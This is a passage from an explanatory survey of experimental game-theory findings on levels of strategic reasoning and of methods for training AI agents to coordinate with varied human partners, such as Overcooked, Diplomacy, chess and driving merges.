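They also measured how much a player would earn by using these predictions, which is closer to what an agent's designer wants to know. In one group of 22 games, the participants earned 328 in total. A player who knew exactly how often people chose each option would have earned 708. A player who best responded to the cognitive-hierarchy predictions, with the average level taken from other experiments, would have earned 460, and one who best responded to the Nash equilibrium would have earned 311. Across five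 groups of games, best responding to the model's predictions would have achieved between 17% and 71% of the possible gain.

The default average level of 1.5 can still predict behaviour badly. When two people play the guessing game, the lower number always wins, so everybody at level 1 or above should guess 0. The default puts 78% of players at those levels, but far fewer guess 0. In games where the target is more than the average and the equilibrium is the highest number allowed, the fitted average level was close to 0. The default also puts 22% of people at level 0, but Stahl and Wilson found almost none. Some of that 22% may be people whose behaviour the model cannot otherwise explain.

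A good fit is also weaker evidence for a model that has more freedom to match the data. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) gives a game with two options in which level-1 players choose A and level-2 players choose B. If a researcher can choose the shares of the levels after seeing the data, the model fits any result, because a 37% rate of A is taken to mean that 37% of people are at level 1. If the shares must follow a Poisson distribution, the predicted rate of A is between 50% and 62.5%, so an experiment can contradict the model. Goeree and García-Pola tested level-k on a range of games and rejected its predictions about choices in most of them. In one pair of games, the model predicted identical behaviour but people behaved differently. They are proposing a rival theory, but the objection about free shares holds regardless. An agent can address it by estimating the shares from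 some games and testing the predictions on others, as Camerer and colleagues did.

### Replying to the average in the 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game that makes players' levels easier to identify. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The natural starting point is 20, the most anyone can have for certain. A level-1 player undercuts that by asking for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and a level-3 player asks for 17.

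Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory play the game. The last column below gives each request's average payoff against these students, which is the request plus 20 times the share who asked for one more.

| Request | Share of students | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 32% | 23.0 |
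| 16 | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 13% | 14.2 or less |

The average request was 17.1. An agent that treated everybody as this average player would ask for 16 and expect 36 shekels, its own 16 plus the 20-shekel bonus. It would get only 22.4 on average, because just 32% of students asked for 17. Asking for 17 pays 23.0 on average, since nearly as many students asked for 18 and the agent keeps an extra shekel. The most common request was also 17, so an agent that assumed everybody made the most common request would make the same mistake.

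The difference of 0.6 shekels is small and uncertain. Asking for 16 would pay more if the share who asked for 17 were over five percentage points higher than the share who asked for 18. With only 108 students, that could happen in about one sample in three. The agent's larger error is its confidence that it will get the bonus, which it gets less than a third of the time.

An agent that replied to the average request would do poorly in a second version of the game, which 72 other students played. In this version, a request of 20 also earned the bonus if the other player asked for 11. This should make little difference because hardly anyone asks for 11, but it drew attention to 20. More students expected others to choose 20, and 47% asked for 19. The average request was now about 18.4. An agent that rounded this to 18 and asked for 17 would earn 21.4 on average, compared with 27.4 if it asked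 for 18. An agent that had learned the best reply from the original game would also ask for 17, and earn over a fifth less than it could have.

Very few students went beyond three steps in either version. To check whether they stopped because each step costs a shekel, Arad and Rubinstein tried a third version in which every number from 11 to 19 guaranteed 17 shekels. Again, 84% chose a number from 17 to 20.

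After the game, the students explained their choices in writing. Most of those who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described step-by-step reasoning. Those who asked for less often said they had guessed, so a request of 13 isn't good evidence of seven steps of reasoning. A request of 20 is also ambiguous, because a student might choose it after thinking about the game and deciding not to gamble. Arad and Rubinstein fitted a model with levels 0 to 3 and estimated that 82% of the reasoning players were at levels 2 and 3, but the fit required an error rate of 32%.

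### Whether a level stays with a person

An agent can use the share of people at each level of strategic reasoning without knowing any individual's level. But it can use a level as a label for one person only if that person's level carries over from the game in which the agent observed them to the one they are playing now.

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this directly in the published version of *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*. In their experiment, 116 students at Ohio State University played ten games from two families. Six were guessing games of the kind Costa-Gomes and Crawford used. The other four were undercutting games, in which each player picks a number, and a player who picks exactly one less than the other wins $10 from them. In the simplest of these, the numbers ran from 1 to 7, and a player who expected the other to pick above 4 did best by picking 4.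 A level-1 player therefore picks 4, a level-2 player picks 3 and a level-3 player picks 2.

People's levels in the undercutting games did not correlate with their levels in the guessing games. If Ann reasoned further than Bob in the undercutting games, that did not predict which of them would reason further in the guessing games. Individual levels were moderately stable within the undercutting games but not stable at all within the guessing games. The overall distribution of levels looked much like those in earlier studies, so a model could have predicted the group reasonably well while failing to predict individuals' levels from one type of game to the other.

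Georganas and colleagues also gave the students five short tests, including an intelligence test, a memory test and one that asks people to read emotions from photographs of eyes. The scores generally did not predict the students' levels. In this study, education and test scores would give an agent little help in identifying deep reasoners, although some other studies have found that people with higher cognitive scores guess lower in the guessing game.

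Georganas and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is only one of several ways people decide what to do in a game. A payoff table in which each number undercuts the next may prompt step-by-step reasoning, while a guessing game with unfamiliar ranges may prompt a different approach. They note that Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave longer instructions and first tested whether people could work out a best response, which may have taught some participants to reason in steps. If so, a designer who measures people's levels of reasoning after a careful tutorial may overestimate how many reason that way in ordinary use.

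The 11–20 game can show how much stability a label needs. Suppose an agent has seen someone ask for 19, labels them level 1 and meets them again. Suppose also that with probability r this person repeats their request, and otherwise chooses like a random student from the table. If the agent trusts the label and asks for 18, its expected payoff is

18 + 20 × (r + 0.12(1 − r))

If it ignores the label and asks for 17, its expected payoff is

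17 + 20 × 0.30(1 − r)

When r is 0, trusting the label pays 20.4 shekels and ignoring it pays 23.0. When r is 0.5, trusting it pays 29.2 and ignoring it pays 20.0. The two break even at an r of about 0.11, so even a weak tendency to repeat would make the label useful in the same game. In a different game r may be 0, and trusting the label then loses 2.6 shekels each time. The agent should therefore store what the person did and in which game, and check whether this record predicts anything before it acts on a general label such as "level 1". The same check is needed for a driver model that assigns a level to the car in the next lane.

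### Incentives and beliefs about the opponent

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) suggests why levels change. In its model, people behave as if they weigh the benefit of another step of reasoning, which depends on the payoffs, against the mental effort, which depends on the person and the game. How deeply someone has reasoned limits what they do, but their choice also depends on how deeply they think their opponent has reasoned. For example, a chess master who could manage six steps may choose a level-1 action against a child.

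Alaoui and Penta tested this by varying the payoffs and what people knew about their opponents. Behaviour became more sophisticated when the stakes were higher. But the stakes rose for both players at once, so people may have thought harder themselves or expected their opponents to think harder.

Camerer and colleagues report a similar pattern in a version of the guessing game with an equilibrium of 72. The fitted average level was 4.9 when $4 per person was at stake in each round and 2.0 when $1 was. Only 14 people played for the higher stakes, and the margins of error overlap. If the effect is real, levels measured in a low-stakes classroom game would be too low for a business negotiation.

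People's beliefs about their opponent matter especially for an AI agent, because its presence may change those beliefs. Suppose two students ask for 18 in the 11–20 game. One cannot follow the reasoning any further, while the other can but thinks that most people ask for 19. If they are told that their opponent is a strong computer program, the first will probably ask for 18 again, but the second may switch to 17 or 16. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, proves that in the cognitive-hierarchy model, treating a level as a limit on reasoning generally predicts the same choices as treating it as a consequence of beliefs. So an agent cannot distinguish the two students from their requests for 18 alone, and has to see how they respond when the opponent changes.

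Georganas and colleagues varied the opponent. Each student played against a random student, the student with the best test scores and the student with the worst. Some changed their choices against the stronger opponent, but neither their own test scores nor their levels of strategic reasoning predicted who would. To predict how a person will treat it, an agent therefore needs records of people playing against that agent, or against something they regard the same way.

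### Professionals

Most of these averages come from students, so a designer needs to know whether they hold for people who reason about others for a living. Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to guessing games with an equilibrium of 0 in several groups:

| Group | People | Average guess | Fitted average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
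| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Students at Caltech, a science university | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

The chief executives guessed like ordinary students and the portfolio managers like students at Caltech, so "professional" is not a useful type here. Portfolio managers may do better because much of their work is predicting what other investors will do. However, there were only 26 of them, and the 90% range for their average level is 2.0 to 3.7. The newspaper readers chose to enter, so they probably like puzzles more than readers in general do. When the target is two thirds of the average guess, the winning number is about 25 in a group that averages 37.9 and about 13 in a group that averages 19.1. An agent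 that used the default level of 1.5 would guess 22, which might do well against the chief executives but would lose to the game theorists.

Experiments with footballers test whether a skill from working life carries over to an unfamiliar game. In penalty kicks, strikers become easy to stop if they favour one side too much or if their next choice depends on the last. Suppose a striker scores 60% of the time when the goalkeeper dives to the correct side and 90% of the time otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time, independently of earlier kicks, and the striker scores 75% of the time. A striker who alternates between left and right also chooses each side half the time, but a goalkeeper who notices the pattern can dive to the correct side every time and cut the scoring rate to 60%.

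In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in *Experientia Docet* that professional footballers came very close to equilibrium play in a laboratory version of the penalty kick and in a card game that was new to them. Their successive choices also appeared independent. University students did much worse in both games. This suggested that models fitted to students would underestimate people with relevant experience.

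Two papers in 2010 disputed this. Levitt, List and Reiley, in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tested American professional footballers, world-class poker players, bridge professionals and students, and found that none of these groups generally played close to the equilibrium. They thought the professionals probably could not transfer their skill to an unfamiliar setting. Wooders, in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data. Footballers who had chosen an option too often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it too rarely in the second, as though they were correcting their totals. This kept their overall frequencies close to the equilibrium, but it meant that their choices were not independent. The students fitted the theory better in this respect.

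Wooders's finding matters for an agent whichever side is right about transfer. An agent that tracks only how often a footballer chooses each option would find nothing to exploit, but if it also tracked earlier choices, it could predict the corrections, just as the goalkeeper could predict the striker who alternates.

Studies of chess players have produced a similar dispute over the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let the money on the table grow. Whoever ends it takes the larger share. At the last move, the player does better by ending the game than by passing, so the other player should end it one move earlier. By the same argument, the first player should end it at once. Most people don't, and both players usually earn more as a result. *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reported that most of the highly ranked chess players tested stopped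 at the first move, and that every grandmaster did. *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2011) reported that world-class chess players almost never stopped at the first move.

Levitt, List and Sadoff also had their players try a counting game that tests backward reasoning but involves no trust or cooperation. Many players solved it, but their success was not systematically related to how they played the centipede game. A chess player may therefore understand the argument for stopping and still pass, hoping that the opponent will pass too. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory experiment, students came closer to the equilibrium when they played against chess players, which suggests that beliefs about the opponent matter. Such beliefs could explain part of the gap between the two studies, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. It is therefore not yet safe to build an agent that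 assumes chess players stop at once, or one that assumes they behave like everyone else.

### Learning the differences from data

A designer can also train a model to predict choices directly instead of choosing between these theories. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected tens of thousands of human decisions in thousands of computer-generated two-player games and trained a neural network on them. The network predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories, including those based on levels. They then built a simpler version to find out what the network had learned, and found that people's ability to choose the best option and to reason about the other player depended heavily on how complicated the game was. This agrees with Georganas and colleagues' finding that a person's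 level depends partly on the game.

Such a network still models the average player if its only input is the game, so its better accuracy shows that the theories missed something about situations. To capture differences between individuals, it would also need input about each person, such as their earlier choices.

*Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning* (Xu, Cheng and Chen, 2023) uses earlier choices in this way. It starts from a cognitive hierarchy in which players at each level choose better options more often but not always, but does not assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution. The method begins with arbitrary shares of players at each level and works out what each level would do. It then finds the mix of levels that best matches each person's record and averages these mixes to get new shares. Because the new shares change what the higher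 levels expect, the method repeats these steps until the shares stop changing.

Xu and colleagues tested the model on laboratory data from a game in which the winner is the player who picks the lowest number that nobody else has picked. Each group played 49 rounds, far more than in most experiments. By their measure of distance between predicted and actual choices, the model fit close to 50% better than it did with Poisson shares. Some of that improvement is expected because the model has more freedom to match the data, and a fit to past rounds doesn't show how well it would predict the same people in another game.

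The method describes a person as a mix of levels, for example 60% level 1 and 40% level 2. This fits the evidence better than a single fixed level because people change from one decision to the next. But a mix estimated from only a handful of observations is little more than a guess. An agent that meets a stranger has no record of that person's decisions, so it must start from the share of the population at each level, preferably measured in the same kind of game and for similar stakes.

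## Building a model that covers different partners

An agent can predict a single guess from the shares of people who reason one step or two. Working beside someone in a kitchen takes hundreds of predictions in a row, and designers usually get them from one of four kinds of model:

| Model | What speaks for it | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| One clone of human play | It copies real habits, such as pausing, that no theory would supply | Recordings of people doing the task |
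| A model that takes skill or identity as input | It keeps known differences apart instead of averaging them | Recordings with a rating or a name attached |
| A population of simulated partners | It can include behaviour that nobody has recorded | A simulator and a good guess about how people differ |
| A learned generator of partners | It fills the gaps between the partners in the data | Recordings of many partners, human or simulated |

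The designer can then have the agent practise with the model in a simulator and reward it for the team's score, which is reinforcement learning. If partners with policy sᵢ make up a share wᵢ of those the agent will meet, and V(π, sᵢ) is the average score of the agent's policy π over a whole game with one of them, the agent should maximise

Σ wᵢ V(π, sᵢ)

In this formula the partner stays the same throughout a game, but a single clone fitted to everyone's games usually chooses each action as though a new person had just stepped in. The car that treated three refusals to yield as independent made the same error.

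### One cloned partner

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Carroll and colleagues. In their simplified *Overcooked*, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The experiment used five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collide and another where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

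Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the recordings at random into two halves and trained a clone on each half. One clone became the agent's training partner, and the other became the proxy human, a model that stands in for a person when a designer tests an agent. Using two clones made it harder for an agent to score well just by learning the quirks of one. Before training the clones, they threw out games in which the pair scored less than one person could have managed alone, so neither clone reflects the weakest pairs.

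The agent trained with a clone scored much better than self-play agents when paired with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one of three agents: a self-play agent, an agent from a small group that had trained together, or the clone-trained agent. The clone-trained agent did best in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the proxy human could not do. In the cramped kitchen, for example, a self-play agent carrying soup kept to one route even if someone stood in the way, and people learned to move.

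The gains were also small in the two kitchens where the clone was a poor model of people. The advantage over self-play was statistically significant only when Carroll and colleagues left out games in which people, apparently testing the agent's limits, mostly watched it or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). People who test an agent's limits are among the unusual partners it will meet, so the evidence that a single clone helps is weakest for them.

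Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner, which works out its best sequence of actions from the clone's predicted moves. It did well when its partner was the same clone it planned with. When it planned with one clone and played with the other, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, although both clones came from the same pool of recordings. To keep the calculation manageable, every model always took its most probable action, so if the planner and its partner each waited for the other to step aside, they would both keep waiting. Some randomness might have broken the loops, so the failure is partly due to this shortcut and not only to relying on one clone.

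Wrong predictions do more harm in teamwork than in competition, as the two small games of Carroll and colleagues showed, and the same holds for larger games. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the safest policy a* guarantees some value v whatever the opponent does:

u(a*, b) ≥ v for every b

In a cooperative game, an agent that counts on perfect teamwork picks its half of the best joint plan, a* and b*. Then

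u(a*, b) ≤ u(a*, b*) for every b

The second inequality doesn't limit how much a departure from the plan can lower the score. Preparing for the worst possible partner doesn't solve this, because a partner who blocks the only passage can hold the score at zero whatever the agent does. The agent therefore has to know roughly what real partners do.

An agent trained with a poor clone can do worse than one trained without a clone. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained clones to work across many kitchens, using a simulated person in place of real players. They had one game from each of 40 kitchens and kept half for testing. The simulated person waited on more than half of all turns, and the clone learned to wait so often that a pair of clones never delivered a soup. An agent trained with this clone did worse with the simulated person than a self-play agent did.

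Yang and colleagues mostly fixed this by starting the clone from the network of a self-play agent that already played almost perfectly. The clone could already make soup, so it only had to learn from the recordings how people depart from good play. Agents trained with the new clone scored highest in almost all of the five test kitchens, sometimes by a slim margin. The old and new clones had almost the same average prediction error, so a designer who compared only that number would not have noticed that the old one could not do the task.

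Even a competent clone misses much of the variety in how people play. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared games played by Carroll's clones with games played by people, and found that the clones covered only a narrow part of the human range.

### A model for each skill level or player

A model can distinguish between people if its input includes information about them. Chess is the easiest place to try this because nearly every online player has a rating. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues trained nine versions of a model called Maia, each on games between players in a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each version predicted moves best for players near its own band. Conventional chess engines predicted human moves less well, even when the researchers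 weakened them, because a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a weak human player.

Nine separate models can give erratically different predictions for neighbouring rating bands. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces them with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input, so training on games at one level also informs its predictions for the others.

A rating is easy to get and available before the game starts, but two players with the same rating can play very differently. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' personal chess models capture some of that difference, and can help identify who made a set of moves, if enough of a player's games are on record. Few other tasks have a rating that means the same thing everywhere. A skill score from one task also may not predict behaviour in another, just as people's levels of reasoning did not carry over between games.

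When an agent knows neither the rating nor the name, it can still treat the other players as a mixture. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies at the same time and often need each other's support. They used a version without conversation. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, they start from a clone that gives each move a a probability τ(a), and then shift the probabilities towards moves with a higher expected value u(a):

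P(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

This is the noisy-rational rule with β = 1/λ, except that it gives extra weight to moves people often make. With a very large λ, the modeled player behaves just like the clone, and with a λ close to zero, it nearly always picks the best move. Bakhtin and colleagues' agent treats each opponent's λ as a draw from a probability distribution, so it prepares both for players who follow human habit closely and for players who calculate.

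Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, although B is worth 1 more. A player with a λ of 10 picks B 11% of the time, and a player with a λ of 0.25 picks it 86% of the time. If half the players are of each kind, they pick B 48% of the time overall. A model that gave everyone the mean λ of about 5 would predict 12%.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of the agent in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole works. It doesn't show how much of the success came from using a distribution of λ instead of a single value, because the system also included a great deal of training and search.

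### A population of simulated partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used no recordings of human play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents separately in *Overcooked*, changing only the random numbers each one started from. Agents that train apart settle on different conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right. They also saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners ranging from unskilled to expert. They then trained a new agent with all of these partners, keeping the partners fixed so the new agent had to do all the adapting. They call the method fictitious co-play.

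The early stages turned out to be essential. This is the average number of soups per game over five kitchens:

| Test partner | Trained with all three stages | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Agents with no training | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The agents in the last column had practised with 32 partners who each had their own conventions, but that variety alone did not prepare them for clumsy or idle partners. Varying the design of the partners' networks gave no further benefit once the pool included the early stages.

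Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a range of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to self-play agents and to an agent trained with a clone. This lends some support to a possibility that Carroll and colleagues had raised but thought unlikely, that a clone helps mainly by exposing the agent to more situations. However, the clone had little data to learn from, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and split those between a training clone and a proxy human. The result shows that training with 96 varied partners worked better than training with one clone built from very little data, but it doesn't show that human data is unnecessary.

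All 96 partners also share the goal of scoring as many points as they can. Yu and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every partner in the pool learns to make onion soup, and so does the agent. When a person starts a tomato soup, the agent drops an onion into the pot and ruins it.

Their remedy is to give the simulated partners hidden preferences. Each partner receives its own reward,

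R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ records an event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each weight w is chosen at random from a set of values. The partner learns to maximise R while its teammate learns to maximise the game's score. Many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, so Yu and colleagues keep the partners whose event counts differ most. Half of the final 36 partners have hidden preferences, and the other half simply play for points. Keeping the duplicates raised the pool to 54 partners but lowered the agent's score in two of three kitchens. A designer should therefore count distinct behaviours rather than partners.

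With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 278, while three rivals scored between 16 and 23. With clones of human players, the same method slightly beat the best rival in one kitchen and matched it in two, so a test with clones alone would not have shown most of the difference. The scripted partners were new to the agent, but like its training partners, they differ from one another mainly in which items they handle, so the test favors the method.

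Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, who rated the new agent the most helpful when they could play as they liked. When they had to score as high as possible in a kitchen with several kinds of order, they reached 383 points with it and 317 to 324 with the other agents. In the tomato kitchen, people who preferred onions scored 340 with it and 325 to 344 with the others. Preparing the agent for unusual preferences seems not to have lowered scores much with players who didn't have them.

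The designer still has to list the events that people might care about, and a list of preferences doesn't cover a partner who is merely slow. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, vary people's physical limits instead. In their version of the game *Lunar Lander*, the agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters to land the craft together. Each of the 45 simulated partners has its own reaction time, with an average of 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and 60 to 80 to press the key, and it needs a further pause after each action. It also misses changes in speed or tilt that fall below a threshold taken from studies of human vision.

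Simmons and colleagues compared these partners with 20 people who played the game alone. The people pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited partners 1.62 times and agents without limits 6.12 times. The limits did less to reproduce the differences between people. The average length of a main-engine press varied over three times as much from person to person as from partner to partner. So the method produces partners that play more like a typical person but differ too little from one another.

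No person has yet played alongside the resulting agent, though Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people. So far they have used cross-play, which tests an agent with partners it did not train with. Averaged over four families of partner, their agent scored 251, level with 252 for an agent from a jointly trained population and 244 for fictitious co-play. With new partners that had human-like limits, the hardest family for every agent, it beat fictitious co-play by about 21 points. That is the family it had trained for, and its lead over the jointly trained population was within the margin of error. (Whether cross-play rankings hold with people is a separate matter.)

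Training with a varied pool of partners also helps little if the agent learns to respond to all of them in the same way. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained 16 *Overcooked* partners to differ in style and saved versions of them at several levels of ability. Their agent has one part that picks one of five or six skills based on how the game is going, and another that carries out the chosen skill. During training, the second part gets a reward bonus when different skills lead to different actions, because without it the skills tend to become the same.

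The rival agents trained with the same partners, so the differences in score come from the agents and not from the pool. In the cramped kitchen, with new simulated partners, the two-part agent scored 173 and a fictitious co-play agent scored 138. With 24 people, Ahmad and colleagues compared it only with another two-part agent, which lacks the bonus:

| Kitchen | Rival | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
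| Cramped room | 80 | 118 |
| Unequal sides | 136 | 198 |
| Ring | 46 | 60 |
| Circuit around a counter | 40 | 63 |
| Neither cook can serve alone | 20 | 35 |

These averages are 30% to 75% higher, although the paper's text gives a range of 22% to 47%. The averages are reported without margins of error, so the size of the gain is less certain than the fact that there was one.

### Generated partners

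Every partner in a population takes time to train, and a person's style may fall between those of two partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a model that can produce new partners on demand. One network, the encoder, turns a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises the player's style. A second network, the decoder, takes z and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. Training favours accurate predictions and penalises values of z that stray far from a standard bell curve. As a result, nearby values of z tend to give similar players, and a random draw should usually give a plausible one.

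To train the agent, Liang and colleagues draw a new z for each game and keep it fixed until the game ends. The partner therefore has a consistent style, unlike a single model cloned from everyone's games. The recordings can come from people or from a simulated population. If only a few human games are available, the encoder can find the values of z that match them, and the designer can draw partners mostly from near those values. This shifts the weights wᵢ in the formula at the start of the section towards people, while keeping the variety of the simulated partners.

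Liang and colleagues tested the agents in *Overcooked* with real people. Agents trained with the generator did better than those trained with a clone, fictitious co-play or two other population methods, even when the generator learned from the same simulated partners as the population methods. Contrary to earlier results, human data worked very well, especially in a new and more complicated kitchen. Strouse and colleagues had built their clone from five games per kitchen. Together, these findings suggest that human data did poorly in earlier work because there were too few recordings and they were all used to model a single partner.

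When training partners are drawn at random from the generator, most of them are ordinary. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), a second program searches the generator for partners that the agent handles badly. An unrestricted search would pick saboteurs, so the program uses only partners that the generator produces and looks for high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the score a better agent could have reached with the same partner. A saboteur gives low regret because no agent could have scored well with it. The method achieved the best results to date in its *Overcooked* tests, both in simulation and with people. It gives difficult partners more weight than their share of real partners, which suits an operator who needs the agent to work for nearly everyone but could lower the average score.

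*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also uses a generator, but teaches the agent a different response to each strategy and lets it switch between responses during play. This agent also did well with real people.

Designers can also make new partners by recombining parts of recorded games. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Out*, built a game in which two players carry objects through narrow passages, and recorded over 1,000 games by 36 students. If one player starts and finishes a stretch of movement in nearly the same positions in two recordings, designers can swap the partners' movements during that stretch. The first player's actions are then paired with two different partners. Altering a partner's movements at random would not work, because the two players might pull the same sofa in opposite directions.

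Kang and colleagues also measured how much worse agents perform with people who are missing from the data. They divided the students into two groups, trained agents on each group's games and paired agents from different groups. The share of objects delivered fell by 33% for a simple clone, by 21% for a stronger one and by 14% for the agent trained on recombined games. Some of the drop may have another cause, since two agents trained on the same recordings are nearly copies of each other. In games with 32 people, the agent trained on recombined games delivered 65% of the objects and the stronger clone 39%. That agent also simulates the outcome of several actions before it picks one, so its lead can't be attributed to the recombined games alone.

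### Partners who learn

Nearly all the simulated partners in these experiments have a fixed policy. Yu and colleagues' proof that hidden preferences can reproduce any human policy applies only to people who do not adapt. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their agent, trained with a clone, could not learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because the clone never adapted.

Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, built a human model that learns from experience. In their task, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, 90 times. Sometimes the team saves more people by going to the same room and sometimes by splitting up. The model stores earlier choices and results, gives recent and similar ones more weight, and picks the room that looks best. Seow and colleagues treat this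 model as level 1. Their level-2 agent assumes its partner works this way, predicts the partner's room and chooses its own to fit.

When two programs played together, pairs one level apart did best, especially when the right choice was to split up. Seow and colleagues then tested 194 people with four types of partner. They hid the partner's choices to keep people at level 1, which should have been ideal for the level-2 agent. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, teams averaged 0.64 with a level-2 agent and 0.65 with a level-1 agent. They averaged 0.54 with a partner that chose at random and 0.86 with an optimal one, so both agents could have done much better.

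The most likely explanation is that the level-2 agent predicted its partner badly. With standard settings, the model matched at most 65% of people's choices, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It is also possible that some people reasoned about their partner anyway. When Seow and colleagues fitted the settings to each person, the match rose to 80%. They then replayed people's recorded choices alongside a level-2 agent that used the fitted models, and the agent did better in the rounds that called for splitting up. This test favors the method, because each model was fitted to the same choices it predicted, and the recorded people could not react to the new agent. With a stranger, the agent would have to fit the model while they were already working together.

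## Recognising an unusual actor during the interaction

An agent that meets a stranger starts from what it knows about people in general, such as the share of drivers who yield. The stranger's actions then give evidence of what kind of actor they are, but the agent can use that evidence only if it still has time to change its plan.

### Updating over types

Suppose every driver is one of two types. In any half second, a yielding driver slows down with probability 0.7 and a non-yielding driver with probability 0.1. After each half second, Bayes' rule revises the probability of each type:

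P(type | action) ∝ P(action | type) × P(type)

Dividing by the sum over all types makes the probabilities add up to 1. A non-yielding driver has a 0.9 probability of going a half second without slowing, compared with 0.3 for a yielding driver, so each half second without slowing triples the odds that the driver will not yield. If 5% of drivers are non-yielding, those odds start at 1:19 and rise to 3:19 after one half second, 9:19 after two and 27:19 after three. For a bus, a designer might start from 50% instead.

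| Half seconds without slowing | Distance covered at 15 mph | Chance of a non-yielding driver, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 3.4 m | 14% | 75% |
| 2 | 6.7 m | 32% | 90% |
| 3 | 10.1 m | 59% | 96% |

If the car's estimate starts at 5%, it takes three seconds to pass 95%, and the other vehicle travels 20 metres in that time. Starting at 50% takes half as long, so recognising a bus by its shape saves the car about a second and a half of watching.

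The car can avoid much of this delay by waiting to pull out until it has evidence that the other driver will yield. In the merge where success is worth 1 and a crash is worth −20, it should pull out only if the chance that the driver won't yield is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%, assuming that yielding drivers always yield in the end. Each half second that the driver spends slowing divides the odds that they won't yield by seven. For an ordinary car, one half second cuts the chance from 5% to 0.7%, which is enough. For a bus, the first half second cuts it from 50% to 12.5% and the next cuts it to 2%, so the car should wait for a full second of slowing. The slow rise in the table matters most to a car that has already pulled out.

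The calculation treats each half second as independent evidence, but a driver may fail to slow for three half seconds in a row simply because they are looking in the mirror. The error grows with the sampling rate. If the car checked ten times a second and kept the same probabilities, it would reach 59% after 0.3 seconds, on almost no evidence. The probabilities have to come from recordings divided into the same intervals the car uses, and should depend on what the driver did in the previous interval.

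### What the update can learn

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) prove in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that an agent that updates its beliefs about another actor's type will eventually predict that actor as accurately as if it knew the true type. The proof requires that the agent's list of types includes the true one with a probability above zero, and that the actor keeps to one type. It doesn't limit how long this takes, so the predictions may not become accurate within the few seconds that a traffic merge lasts.

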